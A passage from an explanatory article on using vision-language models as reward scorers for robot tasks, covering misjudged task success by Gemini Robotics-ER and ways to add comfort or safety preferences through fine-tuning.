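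A vision-language model can also misjudge whether the robot completed the task. In three errors that Lee and colleagues examined, Gemini Robotics-ER gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, 2 to one that opened it, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey apparently still hanging above the towel. When asked about the first video, the model described the gripper as closing around the handle and pulling. People watching the simulated gripper in 2017 made a similar mistake, but they lacked a clear view of depth. A person could easily see the error in this video. Lee and colleagues think such false rewards help explain why their own model still falls short of human labels.

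Users can tell these models what they want only through the instruction. That may be enough for a visible requirement, such as in one of Liang and colleagues' test tasks, which asked the robot to put down a computer mouse while avoiding another object. But it doesn't help an exoskeleton wearer who prefers one gait and can't say why.

A team could instead reuse the shared model to score progress and collect human comparisons only for comfort or care. Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation covers a downloadable version that includes the preference output. In the RoboFAC test, lightweight fine-tuning worked nearly as well as retraining the whole network. Liang and colleagues also suggest adding a separate output for safety. Adding either comfort or safety would require new labels, and the comfort labels would have to come from the people the robot touches.
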